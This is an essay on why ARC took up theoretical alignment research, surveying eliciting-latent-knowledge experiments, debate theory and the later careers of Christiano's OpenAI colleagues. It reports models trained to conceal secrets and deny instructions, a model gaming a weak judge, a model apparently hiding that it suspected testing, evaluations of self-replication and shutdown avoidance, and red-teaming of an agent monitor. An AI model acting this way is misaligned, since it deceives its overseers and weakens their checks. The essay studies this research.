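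The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide with 8 hidden layers, on which cumulant propagation already performs poorly. For the first main phase, from 18 June to 31 July, the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers and quadrupled the compute budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists a new compute budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run about 65,000 inputs through one network, and total prizes of more than $150,000. The last phase closed on 19 September. The organisers planned to rerun each team's chosen entry on unseen networks and announce the results on 1 October.

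*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry to the first phase in detail and reports a score 4.2 times better than sampling on the 50 public networks. The raw error was only about 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the gain came from using less than the full budget. The entry runs a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs through each network and speeds up the arithmetic. Because it uses the same inputs whatever the weights are, it is probably not mechanistic by ARC's definition. This is a single self-reported result and not a final ranking, but it shows that better sampling can still improve estimates somewhat on deep networks, which is mild evidence against ARC's expectation.

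### Trained networks and real-world inputs

The random networks in the main comparison had four hidden layers and about 330,000 weights, while the trained network that ARC can't explain has 432 weights, so size clearly isn't the main difficulty. Units in a random network are only weakly related, so treating unknown relations as zero works well. But training creates relations between units, because that is how the network learns its task.

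Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part, but they leave the details to future work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that researchers can start from methods for random networks and adapt them at each step of training. In ARC's 2026 overview, a researcher wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win here and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The closest the 2026 paper comes to a test is the copying experiment. Its result is not very encouraging, since the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

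All of ARC's good results assume inputs with a simple mathematical description, but nobody can write a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. Someone has to collect examples of them, which looks like a return to sampling.

ARC's answer is to learn about the inputs from examples but analyse the model mechanistically. Suppose the input to a single ReLU unit is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be zero. Averaging the unit's output over T examples gives a squared error of about 0.341/T. Using the examples only to estimate the input's mean, and then calculating the average output from the formula, reduces the error to about 0.25/T, so the same accuracy takes about 27% fewer examples.

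This gain depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. ARC justifies trusting examples of the inputs, but not of the model's behaviour, on the grounds that training might have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world that way. This seems reasonable for most data but weaker for text that people write to manipulate a model. As of 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the problem, though its researchers thought they could now break it down into specific technical questions.

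### Did compute limit ARC's choices?

None of these projects needed much compute by AI company standards. The compute figures below are estimates based on the stated network sizes and numbers of runs.

| Work | Largest network | Compute for the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues on backdoors | None | None |
| Wu and Hilton on rare outputs | Transformer with four layers and about 60 million parameters | 5 × 10¹⁹ operations |
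| Wu and colleagues on random networks | 12 hidden layers, about 850,000 weights | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations at a width of 256 |
| AlgZoo | 1,408 parameters | Not stated |

The largest compute figure is about 240 times smaller than the estimate for training the language model behind OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work. A modern graphics processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about six days to do that much computation. Most of the computation went into finding the true probabilities rather than running the methods being tested.

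ARC's staff is small too. *Heuristic explanations*, from Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time people work on this agenda. The paper on random networks had six authors, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped fund it through its Alignment Project.

ARC's researchers chose tiny networks because they could not yet explain anything bigger. Scarce compute is a poor explanation for the choice. ARC worked with language models of up to about 60 million parameters in 2024, then spent much of its effort on a network with 432 parameters. Other organisations publish the weights of far larger models, and an estimate from the weights needs no training run. The research problem therefore determined how much compute ARC used, as the research-results explanation predicts, although a preference for theory would look much the same.

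Compute may matter more if ARC succeeds. Christiano wants methods that can handle larger models just by using more compute, and he is willing to drop any that scale worse than training does. Testing whether a method scales that well would eventually require large models. In 2026 he was also hiring someone to secure access to models and compute, but this was part of a plan to automate ARC's own research.

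These choices are also weaker evidence about Christiano than his earlier work. He had left for government by the time Neyman and colleagues proposed the matching sampling principle, and he was not a co-author. The researchers who stayed at ARC, including Hilton, took the work in this direction before Christiano returned to lead it.

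## The same questions studied with large models

ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge involved no training runs. Within a year, other researchers were running experiments on the same subject with language models, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so with some of their most capable models. The results of these experiments give some idea of what ARC gave up by choosing theory and tiny networks.

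### Finding answers without labels

In ARC's vault example, people's labels could not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They looked for the answers to yes-or-no questions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output.

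For each question they wrote two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and did the same for "no", so that the word itself would not give the answer away. They then trained a probe, here a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two statements, the probe tries to minimise

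[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small if the probe gives at least one of the statements a probability near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers scored each probe under both interpretations and kept the better result.

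Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for a tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers left a sixth model out of these averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. They also put questions with wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

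So a model's activations can contain a better answer than the one it gives. But a person's beliefs would also be consistent in this sense, because someone who is sure the diamond is safe is equally sure that it is not gone. ARC's human simulator would therefore get a perfect score too. The questions covered topics such as film reviews and common sense, where what is true and what people believe rarely differ, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

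*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for consistency across a whole set of labels. In one version, a model labels all the questions, and a program removes contradictions and divides the set into parts. The model then relabels each part after training on the others, so that the labels come to predict one another. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several like it have performed as well as training on true labels. That is a strong result for tasks where a model already has the right concept, but the method would not help much with a widely shared misconception, because misconceptions can also be very coherent.

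### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* came closer to ARC's problem by training models to give some wrong answers. Researchers at the University of Washington and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of twelve sets of questions. The 96 fine-tuned models answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic mistake if it mentions Bob. In the addition set, the models accept a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high, such as 24 + 31 = 65.

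In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers and can't trust the model on hard ones. As in ARC's problem, the training data are also ambiguous, because the model's next output matches the truth in Alice's contexts and the probe could learn to report either.

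The researchers measured each probe by how often it scored a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on Bob's own answers set the floor at 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

When the labels fit more than one reporter, which one the probe learned depended partly on where in the network the researchers attached it. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. ARC had argued that something other than the labels must determine which reporter a developer gets, and in these models the choice of layer was one such factor.

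The label-free method from 2022 did less well here, recovering 54% of the gap, and only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones it was supposed to help with. On one model, it recovered none of the gap when the prompts were written in ten or more styles instead of one. A simple anomaly detector, which flagged questions whose probe readings were far from normal, scored up to 0.95, though detectors of this kind did not perform equally well in later tests.

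The experiment is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. We can learn less from it about a model whose knowledge goes beyond that of everyone who could train the probe, because the researchers wrote the short rules behind Bob's mistakes and knew the right answers.

### Weak supervisors, strong students

By 2023 Collin Burns, a lead author of the 2022 paper, was at OpenAI, where he could use the GPT-4 family of models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the supervisor knows less than the model it trains. They used a small model in place of the human:

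1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would recover none of it.

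| Task | Plain training on the weak labels | With the best method for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models are closer in size | Higher, using a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10% | 10 to 20 points more, after extra training on the answers without the ratings |

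The method that worked on the language questions rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The chess method, bootstrapping, is an old idea in alignment, and Burns and colleagues cite Christiano's writing on it. They also thank him for discussions and comments on drafts, so he was still in touch with this kind of work.

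The last row matters most for Christiano's earlier research because it covers the reward model used in RLHF. Recovery was poor in that row, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale badly to models whose behavior people can't judge.

They also checked for the human simulator, citing ARC's report. Students copied their supervisors' mistakes to some extent. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student had started to fit the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which nobody could have found with a single small model.

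Burns and colleagues called their set-up imperfect for two main reasons, both of which make the results look better than they should. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human errors very easily, but it has not been trained to imitate a small model. People had also already written down much of the students' knowledge, which may have made that knowledge unusually easy to draw out. As a partial check on the second problem, they used an old image classifier to supervise a vision model trained without labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

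The first problem nearly invalidates the experiment as a test of ARC's concern. ARC was worried about a model that predicts people very well, but the experiment replaced people with something the model had no reason to predict.

### Models that keep secrets

From 2025, researchers trained models to hide information and then tried to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues taught a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Questioning the model and examining its activations both revealed the word. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of such models, including one that writes as if it knows the user is a woman but denies knowing. The best techniques in every setting were variants of prefilling, in which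 the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets it continue, without needing access to the model's internal states.

Censorship is a more natural case. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have correct information on politically sensitive topics but have learned to conceal it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that prefilling, giving examples in the prompt and training for honesty elicited the most facts, and that the best techniques also worked on the most capable open models.

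*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared many methods on five kinds of dishonest model. In the setting most like ELK, the researchers trained a version of Claude to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that the instructions existed. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't check the denial, but the model carries out the instructions, which shows that it understood them. No method was allowed to use labels from the five settings, so each had to learn honesty elsewhere and apply it there.

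The models were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and a prompt asking for honesty raised it further, to 65%. Asking the model whether a transcript contained falsehoods scored 0.82 at detecting lies, on the same scale as the quirky-model probes. The best method scored 0.88, and probes on activations did worse than these simple methods. Progress was smallest with a model trained to conceal a goal of its own, which was honest 36% of the time after honesty training.

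ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes OpenAI's attempt to reward honesty during training. GPT-5 did ordinary training tasks and, a quarter of the time, had to report whether it had broken OpenAI's policy. The model received a separate reward for the honesty of this confession and kept its reward for the task, even if it had cheated.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why confessions might work even with a judge that models can fool. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. This is likely because cheating is usually easy to admit and verify. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool a weak judge by adding "(12)" after sentences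 of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy kept rising and ended near 100%.

This condition fails in the vault example. If the thief uses a trick that nobody understands, the judge will reject the honest report and accept the false one, which has a perfect picture to support it. Barak and colleagues also expect models to confess only to what someone thinks to ask about.

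Training against a lie detector has a similar weakness, since the model may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports less deception only under certain conditions, such as a detector that catches a large share of lies. Anthropic has also pointed out that a lie detector only scores what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without making a false statement.

### Turning activations into sentences

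The newest methods look most like ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours on a single high-end chip, or the equivalent on several.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the problems with current oracles: they make things up, they give vague answers, and nobody can verify that their answers are faithful. They also face a version of ARC's tie, because an oracle can infer the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, and it may score as well as one that reports what the model has worked out.

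Anthropic's version does not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

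Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that it had decided the user was a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which only the questions had been translated into English. The researchers also found cases where the model seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. Such suspicions turned up more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic.

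Some entrants in ARC's 2022 contest had proposed nearly the same reward, and ARC had objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward requires the text to mean what it seems to mean. They start the training from ordinary summaries and penalise the text for drifting too far, and it stays readable. It still contains false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the passage, though the general theme is usually right. So a proposal that ARC had rejected on theoretical grounds proved useful on a frontier model, which is the best evidence here that ARC's standard can rule out useful tools. ARC's objection still stands, because an auditor who reads for themes would not notice a hidden code.

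### Does alignment research need frontier models?

A few months after the contest, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike and others, argued for the opposite method of trying to align the most capable models available to see which techniques work and where they break. The method relied partly on paying customers, who brought a wide range of real tasks. Some found OpenAI's RLHF-trained models less creative, which the company had not noticed on public benchmarks. Leike and his co-authors thought a solution that works at any level of capability would be very hard to find, and they preferred to build AI systems good enough to take over alignment research.

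Anthropic argued similarly in its 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety". It said that some methods, such as debate, work only with large models, and that some of the most serious problems may not appear until systems are close to human ability. This fits Christiano's experience with debate, which he had expected to work on much smaller models. Barak and colleagues add that alignment training may have to grow in proportion to the compute used for capabilities, which rules out most organisations.

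The reply is that some questions are harder to study in larger models. To test a method for finding out what a model believes, a researcher has to know what it believes, and in a large model that is often unclear. If someone trains a model to say that the sky is green, it may still represent the sky as blue, it may now represent it as green, or it may just have learned to repeat the sentence. Geoffrey Irving, who led the debate work at OpenAI, studied this problem with Cooney and Africa in *Did you lie?*. They found that many of the models researchers had trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on lie detection, good and bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they could verify.

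ARC has no such difficulty with its 10-parameter network, because it can use the weights to explain nearly every mistake the network makes. But that network has no beliefs about whether someone is testing it and no information to conceal, so studying only networks like it would not have revealed the suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI partly conceded this point in its 2022 statement, which lists as a limitation the possibility that aligning much more advanced AI involves very different problems, and that the hardest of them have nothing to do with the training signal. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models know more but are no more honest, which suggests that scale alone does not help with honesty.

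The case for studying frontier models is strong when the aim is to make a particular model safer or to discover behaviour nobody predicted, but much weaker for ARC's worst case. An experiment needs known answers to check a method against, and ARC's problem is what to do when nobody knows the answers. Researchers can hide the answers from the method, as Wang and colleagues did, but they then have to assume that success carries over to questions nobody can answer. Even a method that worked on every model anyone had trained would not rule out the networks in ARC's counterexamples.

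### What more compute would have bought

| Question | Models | Who could study it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model keep track of the truth while its output is wrong? | Open models of up to 12 billion parameters | Almost anyone |
| How does training on flawed labels change as the student outgrows its supervisor? | The GPT-4 family, over a ten-million-fold range of training compute | OpenAI for the full range, anyone for smaller pairs |
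| What does a company's best model leave unsaid? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Can training select the translator over the simulator when nobody can check the answer? | None so far | No experiment yet |
| What counts as the reason for an output? | Too large a model gets in the way | ARC and other theorists |

ARC could have worked on the first question from the start. The models in the 2022 experiment were all public by the time ARC published its report, and three of the four people who ran it were at Berkeley, where ARC is based. Even work on much larger open models now takes little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 70-billion-parameter activation oracle took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than Wu and Hilton used at ARC to find the true probabilities of rare outputs.

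The enabling explanation therefore fits this case poorly. If ARC had turned to theory only because it had lost access to OpenAI's models, it should have taken up these experiments as soon as open models made them possible, but it mostly left them to others. The experiment Christiano gave up by leaving was the one in the second row, at full scale and with OpenAI's own data on human preferences. That experiment produced the best measurements so far of how models generalise from flawed supervision, but the paper reporting it acknowledges that it did not reproduce the failure ARC's report is about.

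## What Christiano's OpenAI colleagues worked on afterwards

Most of Christiano's team stayed at OpenAI when he left. The team had seven members at the end of 2020, and Stiennon and colleagues name them in the summarisation paper: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano, the team lead. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher outside the team who later moved to ARC, wrote in 2022 that four of the seven still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic, so two of Christiano's six teammates had left by then.

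OpenAI's alignment researchers kept running experiments. They trained models to follow instructions, summarise whole books and criticise their own outputs. The book project continued research from Christiano's time there. According to OpenAI, training GPT-3 models to follow instructions took less than 2% of the compute used for GPT-3 itself, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

Christiano's teammates knew nearly everything he knew about the limits of RLHF and debate, but the ones who stayed did not turn to theoretical work. This counts against the explanation that research results led him to theory. His training as a theorist probably explains the difference, though his teammates were also employed to run experiments.

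Hilton thought OpenAI's leadership controlled staff and resources but left particular research directions largely to the researchers. If so, Christiano's management duties limited him more than any instruction about what to study. Hilton wrote this as an OpenAI employee, and two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft. One commenter called his figures on the team true but misleading, because many safety-minded people in other roles, including engineers, had left with Dario Amodei to found Anthropic. Hilton later regretted bringing up the split because he couldn't cover it adequately.

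He also reported that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after Chris Olah, who had led it, left to co-found Anthropic. RLHF work, by contrast, continued after Christiano left.

Three other colleagues are easier to follow up to 2026. None of them was among the seven.

| Person | At OpenAI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | From 2017, but gone before the 2020 summarisation paper | DeepMind until December 2023, the UK AI Security Institute from April 2024, the nonprofit Resolution from 2026 |
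| Jan Leike | 2021 to 16 May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jacob Hilton | Still there in 2022 | ARC, where he was publishing by 2024 |

Three careers are a very small comparison group, and these three people have a public record because they are prominent. A former colleague who lost interest in alignment, or whose new employer gave them other work, would be much harder to find.

### Irving and the theory of debate

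Irving's jobs before OpenAI included work on computational physics and geometry at places such as Pixar. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* also lists a project at Google Brain on training neural networks to prove theorems. At DeepMind, he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of language models and more general AI systems, and he continued to work on debate.

Under the 2018 rules for debate, the honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to win. In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published new rules, called doubly-efficient debate, that limit the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The researchers assume that someone could reach the right answer through a long calculation that consults human judgment at some steps. The honest debater needs an amount of computation that is only polynomial in the length of that calculation,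 and can win even if the opponent uses exponentially more.

A simplified case shows why this is possible. Alice writes out a calculation with a million steps. If her result is wrong, there must be a first wrong step. Bob has done the same calculation, so he can point to that step, and the judge only has to check that one. If Alice made no mistake, Bob has nothing to point to. The method does not help when a network has learned something that it cannot write out in steps, the difficulty Christiano had described in *Inaccessible Information*.

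In 2025, after Irving had moved to the UK institute, he and the same co-authors turned to the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had reported in December 2020. In their prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover cannot reliably correct, which it can do without finding the hidden error.

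Take the 2020 example of 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. Neither side knows which, so an estimator can reasonably give each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If it treats the claims as unrelated, the chance that all of them are true is

(1,023/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 37%

so the argument no longer looks convincing. But raising every estimate by about 0.001 would take the total from 37% to 100%. The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on such tiny changes. An honest prover whose only argument is a chain of 1,024 claims, all of them essential, would have no guarantee of winning either.

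Under this condition, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. This solves part of the problem found in 2020. Nobody has shown that the important questions have stable arguments, or that training would produce debaters who argue this way.

Irving did the 2023 work at a company that trains frontier models, so such a company can employ someone to prove theorems about alignment. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI in 2021, but it suggests that Christiano could have done some serious theory without leaving the industry.

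### Irving outside the companies

On 5 February, the institute's *third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced Irving's appointment as a research director. He later became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said coordination was important and under-resourced. That year he told TIME that AI companies would not find it easy to put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to.

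His new employer did change how he spent his time. According to *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he at first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams.

He could also support other people's theoretical work through the institute. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports the launch of the institute's Alignment Project, the fund that helped pay for ARC's paper on random networks. Amazon's cloud business offered free computing credits for experiments. OpenAI later gave the fund $7.5 million, partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories.

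When Irving left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, because of the scale and access to models. In 2026 he called this "a bad take". He still thought some work went most smoothly there, such as full-scale reinforcement learning or research that needs complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he wrote that people inside the companies easily come to see this work as the important part of the field, and that their safety teams end up trying a fairly narrow range of strategies.

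What Irving wrote is the best support for the constraining explanation from anyone who worked closely with Christiano. He describes researchers drifting towards whatever their employer makes easy, which is a gentler constraint than a manager's orders. He was about to start a nonprofit when he wrote it, so he had a reason to stress the advantages of independence.

The nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, brought together researchers from the institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, covered its launch in June. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments on debate and other methods, and lists heuristic arguments, ARC's subject, among its interests. Its founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problem of access to models. They decided against it partly because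 they expected a company to pull them towards urgent work on current systems, and partly because "we might need to yell" if they found only obstacles.

Irving has now worked on debate for two companies that make AI models, for a government and for a nonprofit. His employers affected how much time he had for it and who worked with him, but he kept returning to the same question.

### Leike and the 20% pledge

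Leike also began as a theorist, with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory. He then worked on early versions of RLHF at DeepMind and, unlike Christiano, stayed with experiments. He joined OpenAI in 2021 because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, as he later wrote in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI put Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a team called Superalignment, with four years to solve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over the four years. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at a large scale.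 First the team had to develop a training method for tasks that people can't judge, check the resulting model for hidden problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said it never received close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra graphics processors. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. One said it had been a problem from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not comment.

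The promise was so vague that the size of the breach is hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. After ten months, the team would have been owed roughly 17%, 4% or 1–2% of the total, depending on the reading. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected several teams to work on. Even so, it disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, so the team could not have received the rest later.

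Leike's last day at OpenAI was 16 May 2024. CNN quotes his complaint that his team was "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time.

Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic to work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", as The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided. All three topics had been part of the Superalignment team's work or plan, and Leike kept almost all of that agenda at Anthropic.

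At Anthropic, he has since argued that alignment is unsolved but looks increasingly solvable. He thinks that if researchers can become confident in a system somewhat below superintelligence, they could use it to do thousands of years of research in a few months. This assumes that some system is both simple enough to align and clever enough to help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes using language models to research scalable oversight. Anthropic reported early positive signs from later experiments on automating alignment training, but had not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

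### Hilton's move to ARC

Hilton's career looks most like Christiano's. He led OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a GPT-3 model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Through it, he wanted to explore ways to supervise models and make them truthful. Oliver Habryka saw the project mainly as capabilities work and as a risky precedent for training models on the open internet.

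In 2022 Hilton also worked with Leo Gao and John Schulman on a problem that Christiano's team had measured in 2020, in which a policy keeps earning higher scores from a reward model while its real quality falls. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the problem across smaller reward models of many sizes. This kind of experimental work suited OpenAI well.

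At ARC he wrote about backdoors, rare outputs and random networks. In his case the agenda, or at least the method, changed with the employer. His concern stayed fairly similar, since both the reward-model experiments and the work on rare outputs are about failures that ordinary measurements miss.

But Hilton chose an employer whose agenda Christiano had already set. ARC has advertised for researchers with a theoretical background, and Hilton has a doctorate in mathematics. We can't tell from the dates whether he joined ARC to do theory or took up theory because he was there. His case is therefore poor evidence that leaving OpenAI by itself turns people into theorists, and Leike clearly left without becoming one.

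### Who complained about compute

Christiano never mentions a shortage of compute in his explanations for leaving OpenAI. This may be because he needed less than Leike's team, which ran experiments on GPT-4 and planned to automate research.

His silence alone is weak evidence. Kahn reports that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. If Christiano signed one in 2021, he may have kept complaints to himself.

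Christiano's next move is better evidence. Leike, who said he was short of compute, went to another company that trains frontier models, while Christiano founded an organisation that had almost no compute. He would hardly have done that if a lack of compute had been his main frustration. If he had depended on models like OpenAI's, as the enabling explanation supposes, he could have looked for another employer that had them, and several of his colleagues were founding one at the time.

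By 2026, a theorist could also want a lot of compute. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. It plans to spend heavily on running AI models that help with proofs and on processors for small and medium experiments, but it rules out large training runs.

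## Christiano's later choices: model evaluations, government and the return to ARC

ARC got access to frontier models within two years of Christiano's leaving OpenAI. A team at ARC tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Christiano at OpenAI, ran the team and reported to him.

### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

The team wanted to know whether either of two models could get money and computers, make copies of itself and avoid being shut down. The team let the models run code and pass tasks to copies of themselves, then tested individual steps, such as sending someone a phishing email, setting up a language model on a new server or getting a person to do an online task. ARC concluded that neither model appeared able to do all this on its own.

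These tests had little to do with ARC's theoretical research. An early web page from the team, which later became METR, describes the project as largely separate from the rest of ARC, with Christiano as an adviser. The team was exploring whether to set safety standards for AI companies. Such standards could make it harder for companies to casually go ahead with a dangerous model and give them more reason to fund alignment research.

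Christiano kept his own research on heuristic explanations and backdoors, even though this was an obvious time to return to experiments if he had turned to theory only because he had lost OpenAI's models. His choice weakens the enabling explanation, but only somewhat, because ARC could prompt GPT-4 but could not fine-tune it. Repeating the RLHF work, or training a reporter of the kind ARC's first report describes, would have required much deeper access.

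METR announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took its present name on 4 December. Christiano was a technical adviser to METR and a member of its board, but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. METR has continued the same kind of work on a larger scale. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. An outsider could hardly have done that at OpenAI in 2021, so researchers who want to measure the risks of frontier models now have less need to work for a company than Christiano did then.

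### Government work from 2024

Christiano took the job at the U.S. AI Safety Institute about four months after METR became independent. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he has worked there under two administrations. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work there has included testing frontier models and working on ways to reduce their risks. This is much closer to what Barnes's team did than to ARC's theorems.

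In 2024 Christiano was free to work on theory, because he ran an organisation he had founded to do it. He left anyway, and his colleagues carried on without him. He had also put theory aside in 2016, for applied work. Both times he moved to something that he could help start and that seemed to need doing at the time. These choices do not fit the constraining explanation well, because it implies that he would do theory whenever his employer let him.

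Slow progress may also have made it easier for Christiano to leave ARC. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the dates. In 2021 he expected to know by about the end of 2022 whether his theoretical work was succeeding, and when he left, ARC still had no estimator that met the requirements it had set.

### The argument for going back

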